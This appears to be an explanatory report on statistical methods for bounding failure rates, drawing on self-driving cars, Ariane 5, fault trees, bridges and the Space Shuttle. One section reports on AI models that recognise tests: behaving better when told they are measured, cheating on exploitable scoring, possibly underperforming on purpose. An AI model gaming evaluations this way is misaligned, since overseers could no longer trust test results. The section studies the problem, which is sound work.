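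Deaths on the record also greatly increase the mileage the method requires. In another example, the claim is a death rate 20% below the human one, and the fleet has had 43 deaths. RAND's classical analysis requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the goal is met.

The worst prior for one question may be too favourable for another, so an assessor has to search for the worst prior separately for each question. For example, the worst prior for judging whether the rate is below the human one can give an expected number of deaths that is too low.

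The calculations so far also treat each mile as independent of the last, but failures may cluster, for example when a storm causes one mistake after another. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for assessors who doubt independence, and found that more failure-free results can eventually lower confidence in the system. A moderate run without failures is evidence that the system is reliable, but an extremely long one may be easier to explain by a long spell of easy conditions, during which even an unreliable system would not fail. They therefore advise assessors to check how confident they are before testing begins, since below a certain level of confidence good test results cannot help.

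### When the record omits the kind of failure

Even a conservative calculation can be too optimistic if the record is incomplete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records that show when a system failed but not how.

Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The main software proposes a manoeuvre, and the monitor either allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. The monitor can fail by intervening when there was no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). It takes work to tell which decisions were wrong. After the monitor brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it from logs or in simulation. A company may not have kept enough data to do that.

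The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails on at most about one in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in some upper bound on the failure rate. As long as there are no failures, all the analyses require the same number of decisions, regardless of the missing detail.

Now suppose the monitor fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions, and the assessor wants to know how many more clean decisions would restore 95% confidence in the same bound. If the analysis ignores the kind of failure, the answer is about 10¹⁰. If it takes the kind of failure into account and assumes that each kind has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, the answer is about 10¹³, roughly 1,000 times as many. Without that minimum, no number of clean decisions is enough.

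In a fleet of 10,000 cars whose monitors each make ten decisions a second, day and night, the failure would come after about three and a half months. Restoring confidence would then take little more than a day under the analysis without failure types and about three years under the analysis with them.

The difference arises because nearly all of a reliable monitor's failures could be of one type. Suppose the observed failure was a false alarm. The assessor's stated beliefs allow for a good monitor whose rare failures are nearly all misses. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to give a false alarm, so the observed one is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor *never* gives false alarms, a single one removes all the guaranteed confidence. An analysis that counts failures without distinguishing their type can't take this into account.

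The conservative method guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and model that the assessor gives it, so its guarantee for a model with one kind of failure does not extend to a model that separates false alarms from misses. If the records do not show which failures were false alarms and which were misses, Salako and Muhammad suggest doing the calculation for every possible division and reporting the lowest result. Two unlabelled failures require three calculations, because none, one or both could be false alarms.

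The reliability targets are illustrative, and the analysis does not convert wrong decisions into crashes. An assessor with good evidence about how often each kind of failure occurs in similar monitors could justify a much smaller penalty. But the result gives developers a practical reason to prepare, before the first failure, to record what kind of failure occurs and keep the data needed to identify it.

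### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best-known record to compare with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. By September 2025, Waymo reported 127 million miles with no human driver in the car.

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 127 million miles of driving would result in about 1.4 deaths on average. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 25% chance of no deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would support "safer than humans" at only 75% confidence.

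A growing fleet will eventually drive 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if the record includes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the human death rate counts all deaths, whoever caused them, so a fair comparison either includes this one or removes similar deaths from the human rate. With one death on the record, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. With two, it rises to about 580 million.

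The evidence is much stronger for events that happen more often. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than a human benchmark for the same cities, and large reductions in crashes with any injury. Human drivers have many injury crashes over that distance, so chance is a poor explanation for such a large gap. The study supports the claim that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where they operated. That comparison depends on the company's choice of benchmark, including its correction for minor human crashes that nobody reports to the police. The study doesn't show that the cars cause fewer deaths, or that they would do as well elsewhere.

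A good average can also hide a repeated failure in an uncommon situation. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to correct software that could let them drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such illegal passes since the start of the school year. No child was hurt, so the passes did not add to the count of injury crashes, and stopped school buses are too rare in city driving to affect a per-mile average much. But the cars all ran the same software, so the fault could recur whenever one of them came to a stopped school bus.

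To judge how a car behaves around school buses, an analyst should count encounters with stopped buses instead of miles. If the fleet had met 300 stopped buses and passed none illegally, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the chance of an illegal pass per encounter. That bound would be the same whether the cars had driven one million miles or a hundred million.

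## Deciding whether past results apply to future use

The rule of three bounds how often a system fails under the conditions of its past trials. Applying that bound to the next year of use requires further assumptions. The system must stay the same, so a software update or a worn part can make the record irrelevant. It must work in the same conditions, such as the same roads and weather. Its inputs must arrive in the same proportions, because a car that handles cyclists badly will fail more often if it meets more of them. The bound also assumes that nobody is searching for inputs that make the system fail. If the record comes from tests, the system must also behave in use as it did in the tests, which is a safe assumption for most valves but not for some AI models.

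### Exchangeability

Statisticians express much of this as exchangeability, a condition that conformal prediction also needs. Results are exchangeable if their order carries no information. If an engineer has a reason to expect more failures in next year's trials than in last year's, the trials are not exchangeable, and a bound based on last year's trials does not apply to next year's.

Exchangeable results need not be independent. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, but each head is a reason to expect more heads. Similarly, a safety record is useful because each success is some evidence about the unknown failure rate.

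Whether cases are exchangeable also depends on what the observer knows. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) describes exchangeability as a choice of which information to use, and gives the example of a database of medical trials. If we know only that a trial comes from the database, we have no reason to distinguish it from the others, but if we learn that it is a phase 2 trial, we should compare it with the other phase 2 trials. Similarly, if we know that a self-driving car's next mile will be on ice, we should look at the fleet's past miles on ice, which may be few.

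A long test record may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which each result can depend on the previous one. In the extreme case, every result repeats the first, so only the first test provides any evidence, and a system with a 10% failure probability has a 90% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

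### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was an error in the software of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movements. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

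Part of that software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so the ground crew could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. They used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the alignment to run after lift-off. The developers kept this feature anyway, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

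The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4's path, the number could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit shut down, followed about 0.05 seconds later by the active unit, which ran the same software. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

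More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the error. A thousand launches without such a failure would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on its chance per Ariane 4 launch, but the same software was practically certain to fail on Ariane 5's flight path.

The developers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, to limit the computer's workload. They believed these three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The margin existed on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification. The tests followed the specification, so they left out the trajectory too. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have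 exposed the error.

The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the software about its inputs, and state all restrictions on the use of equipment that contains software. Such a statement would have let someone compare the limit with the new trajectory before launch.

### Restricting the operating conditions

One way to keep a record relevant is to use the system only in conditions the record covers. For self-driving cars, engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. It may consist of certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

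Salako and Muhammad divide the conditions further into "slices". One slice is city driving by day on dry roads, at an intersection with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. A decision made at 15.1 metres per second belongs to a different slice.

Narrower slices contain more similar trials, but fewer of them. A million decisions without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 failures per million. If those decisions are spread evenly over 100 slices, each slice has 10,000 decisions and a bound of about 3 failures per 10,000. An operator can get a better bound sooner by limiting the cars to a few slices, but this makes the service less useful.

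### From an old version to a new one

Restricting the conditions of use doesn't help when the system itself changes, as software often does. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this may be too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They calculate how much the old version's record can add to confidence in the new version if an assessor has good reason to think the new one is no worse.

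One good reason to apply past results to a new version of a system is that the change can only prevent failures. For example, the developer may add an independent monitor that can stop the system. Unless the monitor causes harm, every input that makes the new version fail would also have made the old one fail. Repairing known faults is a weaker reason, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. An assessor can estimate that risk from how often repairs have made similar systems worse.

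Consider an assessor who is 90% confident, for each version of a self-driving car, that it causes at most one death per 10 billion miles. The assessor is also 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, and accepts that neither can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles. The claim to support, at 95% confidence, is that the new version causes at most one death per 100 million miles. The formulas of Salako and colleagues give these distances:

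| Old version's miles without a death | Miles without a death needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 76 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A moderate record for the old version cuts the required distance by more than three quarters, but a very long one raises it again. This is because the assessor allows a 5% chance that the new version is not an improvement, without saying when it is likely to be worse. In the worst case, the new version is bad when the old one was extremely good. Ten billion miles without a death are strong evidence that the old version was extremely good, so they make this combination more probable. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence against the combination, for example from a review of what the developers changed.

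### Confidence bootstrapping

A completely new system has no operating record, so developers often start with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast the fleet can grow.

The conservative method starts with the assessor's probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If this is 92%, the other 8% is the probability that the system has a fault that will sooner or later cause an accident. For that case, the method assumes the failure rate that gives the worst forecast. The worst rate is an intermediate one, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate would probably survive the next period too. If the next period is five times as long as the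 record, the worst case is a faulty system that had about a 70% chance of producing the clean record and has a 17% chance of surviving the next period.

After the clean record, the probability that the system is faulty is

0.08 × 0.70 / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.70) ≈ 5.7%.

A faulty system has an 83% chance of failing in the next period, so the overall chance of an accident is about 4.8%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the system will run without an accident for five times as long as it already has. This factor of five applies to a record of any length, because the worst failure rate changes with the length of the record.

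How far ahead the assessor can be confident depends heavily on the starting confidence. An assessor who starts at 82% can reach 95% confidence about a future period as long as the record. For a period 100 times as long, the assessor has to start at almost 95%, so the record adds hardly any confidence.

The method measures operation in units such as vehicle-months, which a growing fleet uses up faster. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident. These 120 vehicle-months support a forecast for another 600, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the forecast always covers at least about the next 15 months.

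The starting 92% has to come from the design and its verification. Bishop and colleagues consider a high figure plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a factory or a mine, but not for the complex, machine-learned control functions of a car on public roads. They also point out that expensive development has produced very unreliable systems. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

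One accident removes all the confidence, because it shows that the system has a dangerous fault. The forecast also assumes that the vehicles and the mix of driving conditions stay the same, so a summer without accidents cannot justify expansion in winter. The first passengers and the people around them have the least protection, because the assessor can be only 92% confident that they will be safe before the vehicles have a driving record.

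### Inputs chosen to cause failure

All of these methods assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. The overall failure probability is an average over the kinds of input a system receives. If inputs of kind *i* make up a share *tᵢ* of all inputs, and the system fails on a fraction *qᵢ* of them, then

P(failure) = *t₁q₁* + *t₂q₂* + … + *tₙqₙ*.

An adversary, meaning someone who wants the system to fail, can change how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a chatbot always gives a harmful answer to one strange kind of request, which makes up one in 100 million requests from ordinary users. The chatbot will probably handle ten million ordinary requests without giving a harmful answer. But an attacker who discovers the strange kind of request can send only requests of that kind and get a harmful answer every time, even though the chatbot has not changed.

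By the rule of three, after *N* clean requests, *tᵢqᵢ* is below about 3/*N*, so *qᵢ* is below about 3/(*Ntᵢ*). For the strange request, that bound is 30. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the clean record puts no limit on *qᵢ* for that request.

Engineers can use the same formula to design a harder test. If the test contains a larger share of difficult inputs than real use, and the system fails on each kind of input as often as it would in use, the failure rate in use should be no higher than in the test. This can work when engineers know which inputs are difficult, such as those that strain a known hardware limit. When an adversary chooses the inputs, the testers have to guess which ones the adversary will find.

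Adversaries also learn from the results. An attacker who fails tries something different, and one who succeeds may repeat the attack and publish it. The order of the results then matters, so they are not exchangeable, and a month without a successful attack may mean only that nobody has found the weakness yet. People who mean no harm can have the same effect. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, drivers learn that they can cut in front of self-driving cars. A security test is therefore more informative if the testers report how skilled they were and how long they spent, as well as how many attempts failed.

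### AI models that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

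Evaluation awareness can make a test result misleadingly good or bad. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this awareness, notes that a model may behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raises this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report.

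In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that references to being tested became more common in a model's written reasoning as an experimental training run went on.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen counted how often six models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases from real use, so models sometimes suspect a test when there is none.

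All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, possibly because they often misjudged the test's purpose. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in its input. For this behaviour, the test made the models look less safe than they were in use. However, the test cases only roughly match the real ones, and six models are too few to show that other tests also understate safety.

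Another experiment found a bias in the opposite direction. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

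The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws in its scoring, although it had hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's purpose-built tests. A model that rarely cheats in tests it can recognise may therefore be less honest than those tests suggest.

A model's remarks about being tested may be only weakly related to its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added such remarks to models' reasoning or removed them and found at most small effects on the answers. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the finding may not hold for Fable 5.2. Removing a remark also doesn't necessarily remove the model's recognition that it is being tested.

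Researchers can look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so by examining its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the classifier distinguished them correctly more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models have information about the difference, but it doesn't show that they act on it.

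Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act on the belief that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% figure to correct the audit's results.

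More realistic tests can reduce the problem, but a test that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, as OpenAI has acknowledged. Models may also recognize some tests by their subject. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet use these models for. A model that knows how people normally use it could reasonably suspect a test, even if the details are realistic.

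Researchers have also tried to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had created the difference themselves. Nobody knows in advance how a commercial model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and outside testers often have no access to its activations. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

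Running more tests does not solve this problem, because it tightens the bound only for situations like those tested. Developers need records from real use, as in the Codex comparison, to find out how differently a model behaves elsewhere. These records can cover common behaviour, such as whether a model respects warnings, but they contain few or no examples of the rare situations in which a model could do the most harm.

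## Checking a failure probability calculated from a model

When a failure is rare, engineers may not have a long enough operating record to estimate how often it happens. They can instead describe the ways the system could fail and calculate their probability from the failure rates of the parts. Some critics of mathematical safety guarantees for AI think this method is unusual and that estimates for real systems come mostly from past results.

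*Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA workshop (Boyer, 2017), gives the example of the International Space Station, which had operated for about ten years without a loss. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of a loss is about 30% per year, far too high to help anyone decide whether to send a crew.

For such cases NASA uses probabilistic risk assessment, which builds one model of the whole system from many small models of how its parts fail. Engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs developed one of its main tools, the fault tree, around 1960 to assess nuclear weapon launch systems. The nuclear power industry produced the first modern assessment in the 1970s, and according to Boyer every commercial nuclear plant in the United States now uses the method.

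A forward calculation applies past results for a system's parts to the whole system, which has little or no record of its own. The failure rate of a valve, for example, comes from records of valves. Boyer advises analysts to divide a system only into parts for which they have data. The critics are therefore right that the inputs depend on past records, but they are wrong about some of the most dangerous technologies.

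### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, an "and" gate multiplies their probabilities, provided the events are independent. If any one event is enough, an "or" gate adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. An event tree starts with a first mishap and works forward to its possible outcomes.

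Boyer's example is a spacecraft that leaks hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel. The event tree branches on whether the spacecraft detects the leak, whether it closes the valves that isolate the leak, and whether the fuel damages the flight electronics or the scientific equipment. A fault tree gives the probability of each failure. Detection can fail because the pressure sensors or the controller fail, and isolation can fail because a valve sticks or the same controller fails.

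The controller appears in both fault trees, so the two failures are not independent. Suppose detection and isolation each fail in one leak out of 1,000, and the controller causes half of the failures in each case. The controller alone then disables both in one leak out of 2,000, which is 500 times the one-in-a-million figure obtained by multiplying the two probabilities.

An analyst can see a shared controller in the diagram and account for it. It is harder to account for two separate parts that fail together because of the same design error, the same maintenance mistake or the same harsh environment. Risk analysts call these common-cause failures. Suppose that each of two valves fails with probability *q*, and that a share *c* of a valve's failures strikes both. Then

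P(both fail) ≈ (1 − *c*)²*q*² + *cq*.

If each valve fails once in 1,000 demands and the valves fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in a million demands. If 5% of each valve's failures also disable the other valve, these shared failures occur 50 times in a million demands, and separate failures coincide about 0.9 times in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the figure for independent valves.

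Shared failures greatly limit the benefit of adding a third valve of the same type. If failures were independent, the third valve would cut the risk from one in a million to one in a billion. Boyer sets *c* at 4.7% and finds that the risk with three valves is still about 4.7 in 100,000 if every shared failure disables all three. A more detailed model, in which some shared failures disable only two valves, gives 2.6 in 100,000.

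Independence is the condition to check first, because even a small departure from it can dominate the result. In the example of the two valves, the risk doubles if just one failure in 1,000 is shared. Few operators have recorded enough failures to measure such a small fraction. NASA seldom had enough Shuttle data, so it took most of its values for the Shuttle from a handbook of the US nuclear regulator. Boyer gives 0.1% to 10% as the typical range for *c*, which puts the risk for two valves between 2 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

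Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar calculation for a group of AI models that screens a system's inputs for malicious requests. If two models each miss one attack in 100 and their misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But models with similar training may well miss the same attacks. If half of each model's misses are shared, about one attack in 200 gets past both. A developer can measure the overlap by testing both models on the same set of attacks, though an attacker may later find an attack that the set did not include.

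### Load, resistance and the reliability index

A bridge or a building usually fails when a load exceeds the resistance of some part. Engineers know neither value exactly, so they can describe each with a probability distribution. Suppose a beam's resistance averages 500 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 40, and the heaviest load in 50 years averages 300, with a standard deviation of 30. If the two are independent, the margin between them averages 200, with a standard deviation of √(40² + 30²) = 50.

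The reliability index, written β, is the average margin divided by its standard deviation. Here β is 200/50 = 4. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the failure probability is

P(failure) = Φ(−β),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For β = 4 this is about 3 in 100,000. Vrouwenvelder (2014) gives 10^(−β) as an approximation for values of β between 1 and 4, which is right to within a factor of about three.

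The safety factor, in its simplest form, is the average resistance divided by the average load. For the beam it is 500/300, or about 1.7. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the safety factor would still be 1.7, but β would fall to 2 and the failure probability would rise to 2.3%, about 700 times as high. A safety factor is therefore a poor guide to the failure probability unless one also knows how much the load and the resistance vary.

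Most designers never calculate β, because they use safety factors from a design code instead. Under the European standard *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), a bridge designer multiplies the expected road traffic load by 1.35 and most other variable loads, such as wind, by 1.5. The designer then divides the strength of the materials by further factors, and the part passes if its reduced resistance is at least as large as the increased load. For ordinary buildings such as homes and offices, the standard recommends a β of at least 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. For grandstands and large concert halls, it recommends at least 4.3, or about 9 in a million.

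Annex C of the standard calls these probabilities "only notional values that do not necessarily represent the actual failure rates". Their purpose is to set the factors in the code and to compare structures with each other. According to the annex, the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the factors leave out. To address human error, the standard recommends that a separate organisation check the design and inspect the construction of the structures whose failure would do the most harm.

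Annex C also supports the critics' claim about past results. It says the code's writers set most of the factors by calibrating them to "a long experience of building tradition", and relied less on statistical analysis of experiments and field data. That tradition gives less support to a design that uses a new material or has an unusual shape, even if the design meets every rule.

The same code can also produce different levels of reliability. The European Commission compared structural members designed under the national versions of the European codes in 20 countries. The members' calculated reliability varied widely and was sometimes below the target. *Reliability Requirements* treats a calculated risk as a property of the analysis and its assumptions rather than of the structure, and recommends using it only for comparison.

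### Bridge failures since the 1870s

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show how much theory can improve safety. They write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They cite David McCullough's *The Great Bridge* for the first figure and a 2014 doctoral dissertation by Wesley Cook for the second. McCullough's book is a popular history of the building of the Brooklyn Bridge, so the 25% is probably rough. It also covers only new bridges, while the 0.4% covers bridges of all ages.

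The later figure is easier to check. In *Validating Common Collapse Conjectures in U.S. Bridges*, Montalvo and Cook use a database of 428 U.S. collapses between 1992 and 2014. There are more than 610,000 bridges in the country, so the recorded rate is about 0.03% per decade. The database must miss many collapses, since a statistical model gives a rate of about 0.15% per decade for collapses caused by water alone. Water causes over half of the recorded collapses, so the total rate should be somewhat below 0.3% per decade, which agrees with the figure of less than 0.4%.

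Even if the true figure for the 1870s was only 5%, the rate has fallen more than tenfold. Theory can't explain the whole decline, because steel replaced wood and iron over the same period and governments introduced regular inspections. Among modern structures, later changes to design specifications seem to have made no significant difference to the failure rate. One likely reason is that floods can wash away the soil under a foundation no matter how well the engineer calculated the strength of the beams.

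At a rate of 0.4% per decade, about 2,400 of 610,000 bridges would still collapse in ten years, and the owner of one bridge can't tell from the rate whether that bridge will be among them. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis was one of these much safer modern bridges. It fell because of an error in its own design, which no one could have found from the average rate.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost the Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and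 expected to lose only one.

The estimates for the main engines differed just as much. NASA's managers put the probability of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made a rough check from the test record. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is about 500 missions for one engine. That gave 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from known, unsolved problems.

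Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA relied little on calculated failure probabilities. It had experimented with fault trees during the Apollo programme and then largely dropped numerical risk analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything," and argues that this attitude contributed to the accident.

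Managers relied instead on the success of earlier flights. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius, and officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. Nobody understood why the rings eroded more on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out much deeper erosion on the next flight.

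At the end of the Shuttle programme, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's current risk model, which included the lessons of 30 years, to calculate the risk at earlier stages. NASA's analysts undid the design changes in the model one after another, back to the first flight. This table shows some of the results from a newspaper's summary, which Pearlman (2011) relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*.

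| Estimate or record | Risk of losing the Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before *Challenger* | about 1 in 100 |
| Risk assessment of limited scope, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Looking back: flights 1 to 9 | 1 in 9 |
| Looking back: flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 |
| State of the Shuttle in 2011 | 1 in 90 |
| Record: 2 losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

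The table's 1998 figure comes from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The paper's retrospective estimate of the first flight's risk is 1 in 12 rather than 1 in 9. By either estimate, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

The loss of two Shuttles in 135 flights practically rules out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. At that risk, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. But two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely. Assuming the risk was the same on every flight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

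The retrospective figures are estimates too. NASA completed its first 24 flights without a loss, but if these figures are right, the chance of that was only about 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the early risk.

Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed the main causes of the risk. It fell in steps, mostly after the *Challenger* accident and the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, and sometimes rose. In the late 1990s, an environmental rule led NASA to stop using Freon when it applied foam to the external fuel tank. More foam then broke off and struck the Shuttle, and Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the risk of losing the crew by about 80%.

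### Failures missing from the model

A fault tree includes only the failures that the analysts thought of. To find out how much this matters, Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the Shuttle's early risk as if the causes of the two accidents were still unknown. They estimate that the true risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times the figure a detailed assessment would have given at the time. By the 87th flight, the ratio had fallen to about three.

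Benjamin and colleagues found a similar ratio for nuclear reactors. The Reactor Safety Study, the 1970s assessment, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By their count, there were three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one in 5,000. The comparison is rough because the study was about American reactors, and only the Three Mile Island accident happened in the United States. Also, three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents would give a higher rate.

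The causes of the accidents are more informative than the ratio. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, and the study had not included this in its calculation. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a risk analysts already knew about.

The gap between predicted and actual failure rates seems to be largest for new designs. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new rockets fail more often on early flights than risk assessments predict, because the assessments usually describe a mature rocket after engineers have fixed its early faults. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total early risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets,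 and three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for the Delta rocket, which reused proven parts of an older design. In each programme, the total risk halved after roughly 40 flights.

Many of the failures missing from a model start with human mistakes. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than 50 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and judged that human mistakes were the main root cause far more often than faulty parts. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a zero instead of a one in an exponent in the flight software. The people who checked the software didn't notice the error, and the tests used default values instead of the flight values. Data on how often valves and sensors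 fail would not have helped to predict this accident.

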